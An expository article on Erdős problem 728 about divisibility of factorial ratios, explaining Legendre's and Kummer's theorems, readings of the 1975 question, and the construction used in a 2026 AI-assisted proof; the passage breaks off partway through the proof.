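# Erdős problem 728 on dividing factorials, and the proof by GPT-5.2 Pro

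## Factorials, binomial coefficients and counting carries

Erdős problem 728 is a number theory question about when one product of factorials divides another. In *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975) asked whether n!(a+b−n)!/(a!b!) can be a whole number when a and b are both sizeable fractions of n and a+b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. Two AI systems proved in January 2026 that it can, and Sothanaphan (2026) rewrote their proof as ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

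The proof needs few mathematical tools. Most of it relies on a theorem Ernst Kummer proved in 1852, which turns a question about dividing very large numbers into one about the carries when adding numbers by hand.

### One prime at a time

A whole number d divides N when N = dq for some whole number q. The factorial n! is the product 1·2·3···n, with 0! = 1 by convention, and the binomial coefficient is

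C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!),

the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Because it counts something, it has to be a whole number, though this is hardly obvious from the fraction. The ones that matter most here are the central binomial coefficients C(2m,m) = (2m)!/(m!m!), which sit in the middle of the even rows of Pascal's triangle. For m = 1 to 6 they are 2, 6, 20, 70, 252 and 924.

Factorials quickly become too large to test divisibility by dividing (100! has 158 digits), so we compare their prime factorisations instead. For a prime p, let v_p(x) be the exponent of p in the prime factorisation of x. For example, v_2(12) = 2, v_2(10) = 1 and v_2(11) = 0. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents, and dividing subtracts them. So x divides y, meaning y/x is a whole number, exactly when v_p(x) ≤ v_p(y) for every prime p.

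When n = 6, a = 4 and b = 3, so that a+b−n = 1, the expression from 1975 has numerator 6!·1! = 2⁴·3²·5 and denominator 4!·3! = 2⁴·3², and equals 5. If b is 4 instead, then a+b−n = 2, the numerator is 6!·2! = 2⁵·3²·5, the denominator is 4!·4! = 2⁶·3², and the quotient is 5/2. This is not an integer because the denominator has one more factor of 2 than the numerator, and the numerator's extra factor of 5 can't cancel it. A proof that such a fraction is an integer must show, for every prime, that the numerator has at least as many factors of that prime as the denominator.

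### Legendre's formula

How often does p divide n!? Go through the factors 1, 2, ..., n. Every p-th one is a multiple of p, which makes ⌊n/p⌋ of them (the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number), and each puts at least one p into the product. Every p²-th factor holds a second p, which adds ⌊n/p²⌋ more. The count goes on like this until p^j is larger than n, after which all the terms are zero. So

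v_p(n!) = ⌊n/p⌋ + ⌊n/p²⌋ + ⌊n/p³⌋ + ···

Adrien-Marie Legendre presented this formula in 1808, according to *A remark on Pascal's Triangle* (Goodman-Strauss, 2024), which introduces the subject through exercises. One exercise is to find the number of factors of 5 in 132!. The formula gives 26 + 5 + 1 = 32.

There is a second form, which uses the digits of n in base p. Write n = a_0 + a_1·p + a_2·p² + ···, where each digit a_i lies between 0 and p−1, and let s_p(n) be the sum of these digits. Then

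v_p(n!) = (n − s_p(n))/(p − 1).

To get this from the first form, notice that ⌊n/p^i⌋ is what remains of n after its last i digits drop off. Removing one digit more and multiplying by p leaves the same number with a zero in its last place, so the difference is the digit itself:

a_i = ⌊n/p^i⌋ − p·⌊n/p^(i+1)⌋.

Adding these equations over all i gives s_p(n) on the left. On the right, the first terms sum to n + v_p(n!), since the i = 0 term is n and the others form Legendre's sum. The second terms, which are subtracted, sum to p·v_p(n!). Hence s_p(n) = n − (p−1)·v_p(n!), which rearranges to the digit-sum form. For the exercise above, 132 in base 5 is 1012, with digit sum 4, and (132 − 4)/4 is again 32.

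### Kummer's theorem

By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of a prime p in C(x+y,x) equals the number of carries when x and y are added in base p. A carry is the 1 that passes to the next place when two digits, plus any incoming carry, add up to p or more.

The proof takes two steps from Legendre's formula. Since C(x+y,x) = (x+y)!/(x!y!), its exponent is v_p((x+y)!) − v_p(x!) − v_p(y!). Put the digit-sum form into each term. The numbers x+y, x and y cancel, and what is left is

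v_p(C(x+y,x)) = (s_p(x) + s_p(y) − s_p(x+y))/(p − 1).

So the exponent measures how much digit sum the addition loses. The second step is to see that every carry loses exactly p−1. In column i, let x_i and y_i be the two digits, z_i the digit of the answer, c_i the incoming carry and c_(i+1) the outgoing one, each carry being 0 or 1. Then

x_i + y_i + c_i = z_i + p·c_(i+1).

We sum this equation over all columns and write c for the number of carries. The first column has no incoming carry and the last has no outgoing one, so the incoming and outgoing carries each total c. The sum is therefore s_p(x) + s_p(y) + c = s_p(x+y) + p·c, which rearranges to s_p(x) + s_p(y) − s_p(x+y) = (p−1)·c. Dividing by p−1 gives the theorem.

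Goodman-Strauss uses the base-7 sum 253 + 415 = 1001 as an illustration. The digits on the left total 20 and those on the right total 2. The total drops by 18 because the addition has three carries, and each carry lowers it by 6.

The second step works in any base. Only Legendre's formula needs p to be prime, and without that the theorem fails. For example, C(4,2) = 6 is divisible by 6, yet adding 2 + 2 = 4 in base 6 involves no carry. The separate factors 2 and 3 in 4! multiply to 6, but counting multiples of 6 misses this.

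The number C(12,6) = 924 is small enough to check in full. Here x = y = 6, so we add 6 + 6 in one base after another.

| Prime p | 6 + 6 = 12 in base p | Carries | (2·s_p(6) − s_p(12))/(p−1) | Factor of 924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 + 110 = 1100 | 2 | (4 − 2)/1 = 2 | 2² = 4 |
| 3 | 20 + 20 = 110 | 1 | (4 − 2)/2 = 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 + 11 = 22 | 0 | (4 − 4)/4 = 0 | none |
| 7 | 6 + 6 = 15 | 1 | (12 − 6)/6 = 1 | 7 |
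| 11 | 6 + 6 = 11 | 1 | (12 − 2)/10 = 1 | 11 |

In base 2, the last column is 0 + 0, which does not carry. The middle column is 1 + 1, which carries, so the first column becomes 1 + 1 + 1 and carries again. In base 5, both digits of 6 are 1, and 1 + 1 does not carry, so 5 does not divide 924 even though 5² divides 12!. For primes from 13 upward, 6 + 6 fits in a single digit, so none of them divides 924. The product 4·3·7·11 is 924.

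### Doubling a typical number

For a central binomial coefficient, v_p(C(2m,m)) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. We call this number the carry count, κ_p(m). The table shows that κ_2(6) = 2 and κ_5(6) = 0.

When m is added to itself in base 2, a digit 1 always produces a carry and a digit 0 never does, so κ_2(m) is the number of 1s in the binary expansion of m. For an odd prime p, a digit of (p+1)/2 or more always produces a carry. A digit of (p−3)/2 or less never does, since its double stays below p even with an incoming carry. The middle digit, (p−1)/2, doubles to p−1, so it produces a carry exactly when one comes in from the right.

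The digits that are certain to carry make up a share (p−1)/(2p) of all digits, which is 1/3 for p = 3, 2/5 for p = 5, and approaches 1/2 as p grows. Carries from the middle digit bring the long-run share of columns that carry to one half for every prime. One way to see this starts from the first form of Legendre's formula, which the number theorist Carl Pomerance uses to derive Kummer's theorem in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2015). He considers the fractional parts of x/p^j and y/p^j, which depend only on the last j digits of x and y. Column j produces a carry exactly when these fractional parts add up to at least 1. When x and y are both m, this means that the fractional part of m/p^j is at least 1/2, and Cui and Yang (2026) use the condition in this form in *The distribution of greatest common divisors of binomial coefficients and their upper*.

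So a carry leaves column j exactly when the last j digits of m form a number that is at least p^j/2. This holds for exactly half of the possible endings when p = 2, and for (p^j − 1)/2 of the p^j endings, just under half, when p is odd. With p = 3, the share is 1/3 in the first column, 4/9 in the second and 13/27 in the third, and it approaches 1/2 as j grows. Diaconis and Fulman (2008), in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix*, recount John Holte's result that half the columns also carry in the long run when the two numbers being added are random and unrelated, in any base.

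How many columns are there? A number m has ⌊log m/log p⌋ + 1 digits in base p. Here log is the natural logarithm: log x is the power of e ≈ 2.718 that equals x, so that log 1,000,000 is about 13.8. (Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal version of the question for proof-checking software, uses the same logarithm.) If half the columns carry, then κ_p(m) is about log m/(2 log p), and the power of p that divides C(2m,m) is about

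p^(log m/(2 log p)) = √m.

A number m just below a million has 20 binary digits. If ten of them are 1s, then C(2m,m) is divisible by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is close to the square root of a million.

This estimate for the power is the same for every prime, but it is less reliable for larger primes. In base 2, the carry count of a number near a million is like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, which is rarely very small. In base 101 the same number has only three digits, so its carry count is like the number of heads in three tosses, which is zero fairly often.

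Adding m to itself in base p produces no carry exactly when every digit of m is below p/2, so such m are easy to count. For p = 3, these are the numbers with no digit 2 in base 3, and there are 8,192 of them from 0 to 999,999. So 3 fails to divide C(2m,m) for fewer than one in a hundred of these million values of m. The corresponding count is 19,683, or about 2 per cent, for p = 5, and 132,651, or about 13 per cent, for p = 101. Small primes usually divide C(2m,m) to a high power because m has many digits in a small base, and about half of them produce a carry.

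A fixed prime usually divides C(2m,m), but 2 is the only prime that divides it for every m ≥ 1. For example, 10 is 101 in base 3, 20 in base 5 and 13 in base 7. Every digit is less than half its base, so 3, 5 and 7 do not divide C(20,10) = 184,756.

### "Almost all", and the notations O and o

Density gives "usually" a precise meaning. The density of a set of positive integers is the limit, if it exists, of the number of members up to x divided by x, as x grows. The odd numbers have density 1/2, and the primes have density 0 even though there are infinitely many of them. A property holds for almost all m when the exceptions have density 0.

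For example, 3 divides C(2m,m) for almost all m. The exceptions are the m whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1. Numbers up to x have at most 1 + log x/log 3 digits in base 3, with two choices for each, so there are at most 2^(1 + log x/log 3) = 2x^(log 2/log 3) exceptions up to x. The exponent log 2/log 3 is about 0.631, so the proportion of exceptions tends to 0 as x grows. There are still infinitely many of them, including every power of 3.

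A result for almost all m is stronger than a result for infinitely many m, since every set of density 1 is infinite but an infinite set can have density 0. Problem 728 requires only examples, but density is a convenient way to find them because if two kinds of bad m are both rare enough, some m must avoid both.

The remaining notation compares rates of growth. MathWorld's *Asymptotic Notation*, following the textbook of G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright, defines f = O(g), for a positive function g, to mean that |f| is less than A·g for some constant A. For example, the number of binary digits of m is O(log m), because it is less than 3 log m for every m ≥ 2. The constant can be arbitrarily large, but it must not change with m.

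The small o notation is stronger, since f = o(g) means that f/g tends to 0. For example, log n = o(√n). At n = 10⁶, log n is about 13.8 and √n is 1,000, and at n = 10¹² they are about 27.6 and 1,000,000. The term o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0. "Almost all" means that the number of exceptions up to x is o(x).

These terms let us state the square-root estimate as a theorem, as Erdős and colleagues did in 1975. For any fixed prime p and any small ε > 0, the exact power of p dividing C(2n,n) lies between n^(1/2−ε) and n^(1/2+ε) for all but o(x) of the numbers n up to x.

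A result for a fixed prime is not quite enough for problem 728, because the primes that cause trouble grow more numerous as n grows. Pomerance's *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2026) proves that, for almost all m, the carry count is at least 0.39·log m/log p simultaneously for every prime p from 5 to 2 log m. The constant is 0.39 rather than close to 0.5 because the argument counts only the digits that are certain to carry, which for p = 5 are two of the five possible digits.

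## The 1975 question and its possible readings

The question appears near the end of the 1975 paper, after the theorems, in what Erdős and colleagues call "a few random remarks" about binomial coefficients. They suppose that a > εn, b > εn and a+b > n + c log n, where ε is a small positive constant, and ask, "Can it happen that n!(a+b−n)!/a!b! is an integer?" They say nothing more about the question before moving on to another problem.

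The wording leaves unclear whether c is one particular constant or any constant, and whether a single example would be enough. It sets a lower limit on a and b but no upper limit. Depending on the reading, the question is trivial, the paper answers it one paragraph earlier, or it stayed open until 2026.

Let the gap be k = a+b−n. The fraction is then n!k!/(a!b!), and the question requires k to be larger than c log n. The comparison with log n comes from an older theorem about a simpler fraction.

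### The bound from 1968

Erdős set the older theorem as problem 557 in the problem column of the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, *Aufgaben* (1968). It concerns n!/(a!b!), without the extra factorial in the numerator. When a+b = n, this is the binomial coefficient C(n,a), which is always an integer. The fraction can still be an integer when a+b is a little larger than n. For example, 10! = 7!·6!, so n = 10, a = 7 and b = 6 give the value 1, with a gap a+b−n of 3. Erdős showed that when the fraction is an integer, the gap cannot be much larger than log n.

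The proof only needs the prime 2. Suppose that a!b! divides n!. Then neither a nor b is larger than n, since a! and b! are both at most n!. By the digit-sum form of Legendre's formula, v_2(n!) = n − s_2(n), where s_2(n) is the number of 1s in the binary expansion of n. Since n! must have at least as many factors of 2 as a!b!,

a − s_2(a) + b − s_2(b) ≤ n − s_2(n),

which rearranges to

a + b − n ≤ s_2(a) + s_2(b) − s_2(n).

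A number no larger than n has at most log₂ n + 1 binary digits, so s_2(a) and s_2(b) are each at most log₂ n + 1. And s_2(n) is at least 1. Therefore

k ≤ 2 log₂ n + 1.

In natural logarithms, 2 log₂ n is (2/log 2)·log n, or about 2.89 log n. When n is a million, a+b can be at most 1,000,040.

In the example with 10!, the binary expansions of 7, 6 and 10 are 111, 110 and 1010, so the inequality before the last step is 3 ≤ 3 + 2 − 2. Equality holds because the quotient is 1, which has no factors of 2.

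The calculation works because n! has roughly n factors of 2 and a!b! has roughly a+b, with errors of logarithmic size. *Problem #729*, a page from Open-access mathematical research insights on a companion question about denominators, gives the proof in this form. According to Sothanaphan, Erdős also observed that log n is the right order of magnitude for the bound, so only the constant in front of it is in doubt.

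### What the extra factorial changes

Now put k! back on top. For any prime p, Legendre's formula gives the exponent of p in n!k!/(a!b!) as

(n + k − a − b − s_p(n) − s_p(k) + s_p(a) + s_p(b))/(p − 1).

But k is a+b−n, so n + k − a − b = 0 and only the digit sums are left. The fraction is an integer exactly when

s_p(n) + s_p(k) ≤ s_p(a) + s_p(b) for every prime p.

In the 1968 inequality, the gap k itself had to be smaller than some digit sums, which kept it below 2.89 log n. Here only the digit sum of k appears. In base 2 that sum is at most log₂ k + 1, so the old argument no longer limits the gap to a multiple of log n.

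Counting prime factors also shows this. If a+b exceeds n by k, then n! has about k fewer factors of 2 than a!b!. Multiplying by k! adds k − s_2(k) factors of 2, which is close to the number needed. For every other small prime p, the shortfall and the number of factors of p in k! are both about k/(p−1).

A small example is n = 16, a = 12 and b = 8, which has gap 4. Without the extra factorial,

16!/(12!·8!) = 43,680/40,320 = 13/12,

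which is not an integer. Multiplying by 4! = 24 gives 26.

We can check this with carries as well. Let N = a+b, which is also n+k. Then

n!k!/(a!b!) = C(N,a)/C(N,k),

because both binomial coefficients have N! on top and it cancels. So the question is equivalent to whether C(N,k) divides C(N,a), and Sothanaphan states it in this form too. By Kummer's theorem, adding a and b must produce at least as many carries as adding n and k, in every prime base. For the example, the two sums are 12 + 8 and 16 + 4.

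| Prime p | Carries in 16 + 4 | Carries in 12 + 8 | Exponent of p in the quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The quotient is 2·13 = 26, as before.

One might expect such examples with large n because the condition is usually easy to meet for small primes. If a and b are both sizeable fractions of n, each has about as many digits as n in a small base. Their digit sums together should usually be about twice that of n, while k has few digits and adds little. For a prime so large that these numbers have only two or three digits in that base, the condition can easily fail.

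### Which constant?

In the passage leading up to the question, Erdős and colleagues use the letter c for two different constants in one sentence. One is the constant in the 1968 bound, large enough that n!/(a!b!) is never an integer once the gap exceeds c log n. The other is small enough that n!/(a!b!) is an integer infinitely often with a gap of c log n. They don't say which of these, if either, the c in their question is.

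Suppose it is the small one. Then the same paragraph already has the answer. Its authors state that, for some c > 0, the number

(2n)!/(n![n + c log n]!)

is an integer for all n outside a set of density 0. (The square brackets stand for rounding down.) They omit the proof and say that it is fairly simple. To compare this with the question, rename the n in their formula m, and let k be c log m rounded down. The top factorial is then (2m)!, so the number 2m takes the place of n in the question, with a = m+k and b = m. Both a and b are at least half of 2m. If (2m)!/(m!(m+k)!) is an integer, it is still an integer after we multiply it by k!, and the result is exactly the fraction in the question.

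For example, with m = 11 and k = 3 we get 22!/(11!·14!) = 323. Multiplying by 3! gives 1,938, so n = 22, a = 14, b = 11 is a solution. It's hard to believe that the authors would present as "one curious problem" something they had just dismissed as simple.

How small does the constant have to be for this to work? Putting a = m+k, b = m and n = 2m into the binary inequality from 1968 gives

k ≤ s_2(m+k) + s_2(m) − s_2(2m).

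Doubling a number appends a 0 to its binary expansion, so s_2(2m) = s_2(m), and the condition becomes k ≤ s_2(m+k). That is, the gap k can't be larger than the number of 1s in the binary expansion of m+k. (For m = 11 and k = 3, the number m+k = 14 is 1110 in binary, so a gap of 3 is just allowed.) About half the binary digits of a typical number near m are 1s, which gives about log m/(2 log 2), or 0.72 log m, of them. No number near m can have many more than log m/log 2, or 1.44 log m, 1s. So if k = c log m, integrality fails for most m when c is above 0.72, and for every large m when c is above 1.44.

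The constant 0.72 is correct to two decimal places. Pomerance proves that for any constant η below 1/log 4 = 0.721..., almost all m have the property that (2m)!/(m!(m+k)!) is an integer for every k up to η log m. Since 1/log 4 = 1/(2 log 2), the prime 2 alone determines where the property stops holding for almost all m. A version with an unspecified small constant is older than the 1975 paper. Sothanaphan reports that the published solutions to problem 557 show that (m+1)(m+2)···(m+k) divides C(2m,m) for almost all m when k is a sufficiently small multiple of log m. This is equivalent because (2m)!/(m!(m+k)!) is C(2m,m) divided by that product.

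So the factor k! is unnecessary if the question is about a small constant, but it matters for larger ones. For c above 2.89 and n large, no allowed a and b make n!/(a!b!) an integer, so in any solution the missing prime factors must come from k!. This suggests that the question is about every constant c, however large.

The text supports this too. The question opens with "Also" and immediately follows the companion question about denominators, which begins "To every c there is a k" and asks for infinitely many n. The natural reading of "Also" is that both conditions, every c and infinitely many n, carry over. One could argue that c is still the fixed constant from the 1968 bound, since that bound, beyond which n!/(a!b!) can't be an integer, appears just before these questions. A proof for every c would cover that reading as well, because it requires an answer for only one value of c.

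### Solutions that nobody wanted

Even once the meaning of c is settled, the answer to the question as originally written is yes for every c, for reasons that involve no number theory.

If a = n, the gap k equals b, and the fraction is n!b!/(n!b!) = 1 for every b. In particular, a = b = n is a solution for every n, and its gap, n, exceeds c log n for large enough n.

Or take b = n−1. Then k = a−1, and the fraction is

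n!(a−1)!/(a!(n−1)!) = n/a,

since n!/(n−1)! = n and a!/(a−1)! = a. Any divisor a of n gives an integer. If n is even, a = n/2 is a divisor large enough to satisfy a > εn for any ε below 1/2, and the gap is n/2 − 1.

The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, found a stranger family. Choose any n and any w ≥ 1, and set

a = n + w + 1 and b = (n+w+1)!/n! − 1.

The gap is k = a + b − n = b + w + 1. The fraction is the product of n!/a! and k!/b!. The first factor is 1/((n+1)(n+2)···(n+w+1)), which equals 1/(b+1) by the choice of b. The second is (b+1)(b+2)···(b+w+1). The b+1 cancels, leaving the integer (b+2)···(b+w+1). Both a and b are larger than n, so they satisfy the lower limits, and the gap is also larger than n.

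| a | b | Gap k | n!k!/(a!b!) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | n | n | 1 | n = 10: gap 10, value 1 |
| a divisor of n | n − 1 | a − 1 | n/a | n = 100, a = 50, b = 99: gap 49, value 2 |
| n + w + 1 | (n+w+1)!/n! − 1 | b + w + 1 | (b+2)···(b+w+1) | n = 2, w = 1, a = 4, b = 11: gap 13, value 13 |

Erdős and his co-authors cannot have had any of these in mind. In each, the gap is at least a fixed fraction of n, far larger than order log n, and the quotient is an integer because the factorials cancel almost completely.

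### Repairing the question

In every one of these solutions, at least one of a and b is n−1 or more. Excluding just those values would still leave similar solutions. For example, if b = n−2, then k = a−2 and the fraction is n(n−1)/(a(a−1)). This equals 420/210 = 2 when n = 21 and a = 15, and it next equals 2 when n = 120 and a = 85. There are infinitely many such solutions, because setting X = 2n−1 and Y = 2a−1 turns n(n−1) = 2a(a−1) into X² − 2Y² = −1, which has infinitely many solutions in odd numbers. These have a ≈ 0.71n, so the gap is again a fixed fraction of n.

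A better repair is to keep a and b below n by a fixed proportion. Sothanaphan gives this condition as

a, b ≤ (1−ε)n for some ε > 0.

It excludes a = n for every n, and also the AlphaProof family, where a is larger than n. For any fixed positive integer j, it excludes b = n−j once n is larger than j/ε, so only finitely many values of n remain for each j.

There is another way to get the same effect without mentioning an upper limit on a or b. Require the gap to lie in a logarithmic window,

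C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n,

and keep the lower limits a, b ≥ εn. Then a can't be close to n, because b already takes up a fixed share of the total. To be exact,

a < n + C₂ log n − b ≤ (1−ε)n + C₂ log n.

Since log n grows more slowly than n, the last term is smaller than εn/2 for large enough n, so a < (1 − ε/2)n. The same argument gives the same bound for b. With ε = 0.1 and C₂ = 10, for example, both bounds hold for all n ≥ 1,500. The upper limit has ε/2 where the lower limit has ε, but this makes no difference because ε is an arbitrary small constant.

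The lower limits are still needed with the window. Without them, we could take a = n and let b be any whole number between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The gap would be b, which is inside the window, and the fraction would again be 1.

This also plausibly explains the loose wording. If the gap can have any size, the conditions a > εn and b > εn are odd, because they exclude a = n with a small b but allow a = b = n. If the gap is of the order of log n, they exclude all the easy solutions for large n. The authors had just been discussing gaps of exactly that order, and probably took it for granted that the question was about them too.

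Google DeepMind's formal version uses the window for this reason. An accompanying note says that the version on the Erdős Problems website, where the problem is number 728, was trivial because it did not restrict a + b to n + O(log n). For every sufficiently small ε and every window C < C′, the formal version requires only one triple (a,b,n) with a, b > εn. This looks like a loophole, because the easy solution a = b = n = 10 is inside the window with C = 3 and C′ = 10. Here a + b − n = 10, which is between 3 log 10 (about 6.9) and 10 log 10 (about 23).

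It isn't one, though, because the condition must hold for every window. The window from 3 to 10 contains infinitely many smaller ones that don't overlap, such as 3 to 5, 5 to 6, and 6 to 6.5, each half as wide as the one before. Each must contain the value of k/log n for some triple, and these triples are all different. Only finitely many triples in the original window have n below any given bound, so n must become arbitrarily large, and the easy solutions don't exist for large n.

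### The theorem

The statement that the AI systems finally proved, in Sothanaphan's formulation, is as follows.

**Theorem.** Let 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2. Then there are infinitely many triples (a,b,n) of positive integers with εn ≤ a, b ≤ (1−ε)n such that

a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)! and C₁ log n < a+b−n < C₂ log n.

The condition ε < 1/2 is necessary. If ε were 1/2, both a and b would have to equal n/2 and the gap would be zero. For the question about every constant c, take C₁ = c and C₂ = c+1. The theorem gives more than this, because C₁ and C₂ can be as close together as one likes. One can ask for a gap between 10 log n and 10.01 log n, say, and there will still be infinitely many solutions. (They may have to be very large. This window is less than one unit wide until n passes e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits, so for many smaller n it has no whole number in it at all.)

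Erdős and his co-authors wrote the fraction, the lower limits on a and b, and the condition that the gap exceeds c log n. The words "for every constant" and "infinitely many" appear in the companion question in the sentence before, and the word "Also" carries them over to this one. Later readers added the upper limits on a and b and the upper end of the window, which are not in the paper. Their best argument for adding them is that the question is trivial otherwise.

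According to Sothanaphan, the problem's wording on the website was still vague when the first AI proof appeared in early January 2026. That proof settled one version of the problem. Participants in the site's forum then agreed on what the question ought to be and counted the first proof as a partial result. A second proof answered the agreed version a couple of days later. The mathematician Terence Tao accordingly described the problem as solved in its spirit, "as reconstructed by the Erdos problem website community". Google DeepMind was similarly careful, writing that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended."

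This caution is fair, but the answer is yes whichever reading the authors intended. Every condition that later readers added makes a yes harder to prove, and a triple that satisfies the theorem also satisfies the looser wording of 1975. The only exception is the difference between a > εn and a ≥ εn, which a slightly smaller ε removes. The theorem therefore covers the small-constant reading, the every-constant reading and the literal question.

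The theorem does not show that suitable a and b exist for every large n. Erdős and his co-authors raised that possibility in the companion question, where they put "all n > n₀(k,c)?" in brackets after "infinitely many n". If "Also" carries the bracketed version over too, the theorem answers only the weaker version, for infinitely many n.

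## The construction, and why large primes cause no difficulty

The theorem only asks for infinitely many triples (a,b,n), so the proof can look for them in one convenient family. Take positive integers m and k, and set

n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k.

Then a + b − n = k for every m, so we can fix the gap k first and look for a suitable m afterwards. The limits on a and b hold for all large n, because b = n/2 and a = n/2 + k, so a ≤ (1−ε)n whenever k ≤ (1/2−ε)n, and k will be about a constant times log n. Even with ε = 0.49 and a gap of 10 log n, the limits hold once n passes 10,000.

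Erdős and his co-authors used the same family in 1975 for gaps so small that k! isn't needed. The example 16!·4!/(12!·8!) = 26 also belongs to the family, with m = 8 and k = 4.

### Two binomial coefficients

With these values, the fraction n!k!/(a!b!) becomes (2m)!k!/((m+k)!m!). Multiply the top and bottom by m!, and it splits into two pieces:

(2m)!/(m!m!) · m!k!/(m+k)! = C(2m,m)/C(m+k,k).

So a!b! divides n!k! exactly when C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m). For m = 8 and k = 4, the binomial coefficients are C(16,8) = 12,870 and C(12,4) = 495, and their quotient is again 26.

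The same step works for any a and b, and gives C(n,b)/C(a,k). By Kummer's theorem, the exponent of p in C(n,b) is the number of carries when b and n−b are added in base p, which in general depends on the digits of two different numbers. We take b = n/2 so that both numbers are m and the digits of m alone determine every carry. We then only have to find one number with suitable digits.

The digit-sum condition for general a and b, s_p(a) + s_p(b) ≥ s_p(n) + s_p(k), leads to the same conclusion. In this family it becomes

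s_p(m+k) + s_p(m) ≥ s_p(2m) + s_p(k),

which rearranges to

2s_p(m) − s_p(2m) ≥ s_p(m) + s_p(k) − s_p(m+k).

The left side is p−1 times the number of carries in m + m, and the right side is p−1 times the number of carries in m + k. So in every prime base, adding m to itself must produce at least as many carries as adding k to m.

For instance, when m is a million and k is 45, m + m can carry in any of 20 binary columns. Beyond the sixth column, m + k can carry only if a carry comes in from the right and the digit of m in that column is 1.

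Without k!, the digit-sum condition would have k in place of s_p(k). For k = 1,000 and p = 2, that would be 1,000 instead of 6. *Prime-Power Rarefaction and a Density-One Lower Bound for Erdős Problem 400* (Li, 2026) proves a criterion of this form for products of two or more factorials.

### The interval bound

How many factors of p can C(m+k,k) have? Cancelling m! from its definition gives

C(m+k,k) = (m+1)(m+2)···(m+k)/k!,

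so its exponent is that of the product (m+1)···(m+k) minus v_p(k!). Write V_p(m,k) for the highest exponent of p in any one of the numbers m+1, ..., m+k. For every prime p and all m and k, the exponent of p in the whole product is at most

v_p(k!) + V_p(m,k).

Sothanaphan calls this the interval valuation bound. To prove it, let N_j be the number of multiples of p^j among m+1, ..., m+k. The exponent of p in the product is N_1 + N_2 + N_3 + ···, by the same counting that gives Legendre's formula.

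Now cut the k numbers into blocks of p^j consecutive integers. There are ⌊k/p^j⌋ complete blocks, each with exactly one multiple of p^j, and a shorter piece left over with at most one more. Hence

N_j ≤ ⌊k/p^j⌋ + 1.

For j > V_p(m,k), none of the numbers is a multiple of p^j, so N_j = 0 and only the first V_p(m,k) terms of the sum matter. Their parts ⌊k/p^j⌋ add up to at most v_p(k!) by Legendre's formula, and the extra 1s add up to V_p(m,k). The sum is therefore at most v_p(k!) + V_p(m,k), as claimed.

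Sothanaphan's version splits the sum at the largest J with p^J ≤ k. It then uses the bound V_p(m,k) ≥ J, which holds because any p^J consecutive integers include a multiple of p^J. The split isn't necessary, since Legendre's sum covers every j.

Pomerance gives a shorter proof, which sets aside the number with the most factors of p. Suppose this is m+i₀ (if several numbers tie, take the first), and that it is a multiple of p^j. Among all k numbers there are at most ⌈k/p^j⌉ multiples of p^j, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. One of them is m+i₀, so the others include at most

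⌈k/p^j⌉ − 1 ≤ ⌊k/p^j⌋

of them. Adding this up over j shows that the other k−1 numbers together have at most v_p(k!) factors of p. The number that was set aside has V_p(m,k), which gives the bound.

For example, let m = 60, k = 10 and p = 2. From the numbers 61 to 70, we set aside 64 = 2⁶. The other even numbers, 62, 66, 68 and 70, have 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 5 factors of 2 between them, while 10! has 8. The whole product has 5 + 6 = 11 factors of 2, which is within the bound of 8 + 6 = 14.

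Subtracting v_p(k!) from both sides of the bound leaves

v_p(C(m+k,k)) ≤ V_p(m,k).

Carries give another way to see this. Suppose the leftmost carry in m + k leaves column j, counting from the right. Then the numbers formed by the last j digits of m and the last j digits of k add up to at least p^j, so counting upward from m, we reach a multiple of p^j after at most k steps. That multiple is one of m+1, ..., m+k, so V_p(m,k) is at least j. No column beyond the j-th carries, so there are at most j carries. In the example, 60 + 10 is 111100 + 1010 in base 2. The leftmost carry leaves column 6, but only columns 4, 5 and 6 carry, so the exponent of 2 in C(70,10) is 3, while V_2(60,10) is 6.

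*On the Prime Factors of (n choose k)* mentions the well-known fact that any prime power dividing C(n,k) is at most n. The interval bound is more precise, because it shows that a prime power dividing C(m+k,k) must also divide one of the k numbers m+1, ..., m+k. For instance, C(9,3) = 84 = 4·3·7, and the interval is 7, 8, 9, where 4 divides 8, 3 divides 9, and 7 divides 7.

### What is left after dividing by k!

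Applying the bound to both the product and the binomial coefficient shows the effect of dividing by k!. Any product of k consecutive integers, including k! itself, has roughly k/(p−1) factors of p, so the division removes about that many. The number left is at most the exponent of p in whichever of the k integers has the most factors of p.

Dividing by k! makes a large difference when m = 1,000,000 and k = 45. Here n is two million, and the 1968 bound limits the gap to 42 if a!b! has to divide n! alone, so a gap of 45 is possible only with the extra factor of 45!. Since a million is a multiple of 64, the number 1,000,000 + i has exactly as many factors of 2 as i, for each i from 1 to 45. The product 1,000,001···1,000,045 therefore has the same number of factors of 2 as 45!, namely 41. But C(2m,m) has only 7, because a million is 11110100001001000000 in base 2, with seven 1s. So the product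 can't divide C(2m,m). Dividing the product by 45! removes all 41 factors of 2, so the quotient, C(1,000,045, 45), is odd.

To show that C(m+k,k) divides C(2m,m), it is therefore enough to find an m with

V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) for every prime p,

where κ_p(m) is the carry count of m in base p. In the example, the highest power of 2 dividing any of the 45 numbers is 2⁵, which divides 1,000,032, so the condition for p = 2 is 5 ≤ 7.

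The condition V_p(m,k) ≤ κ_p(m) for every prime p means that each of m+1, m+2, ..., m+k separately divides C(2m,m), because a number divides C(2m,m) exactly when it has no more factors of each prime p than C(2m,m) does. For example, when m = 5 and k = 2, both 6 and 7 divide C(10,5) = 252, so C(7,2) = 21 must divide it too, and the quotient is 12.

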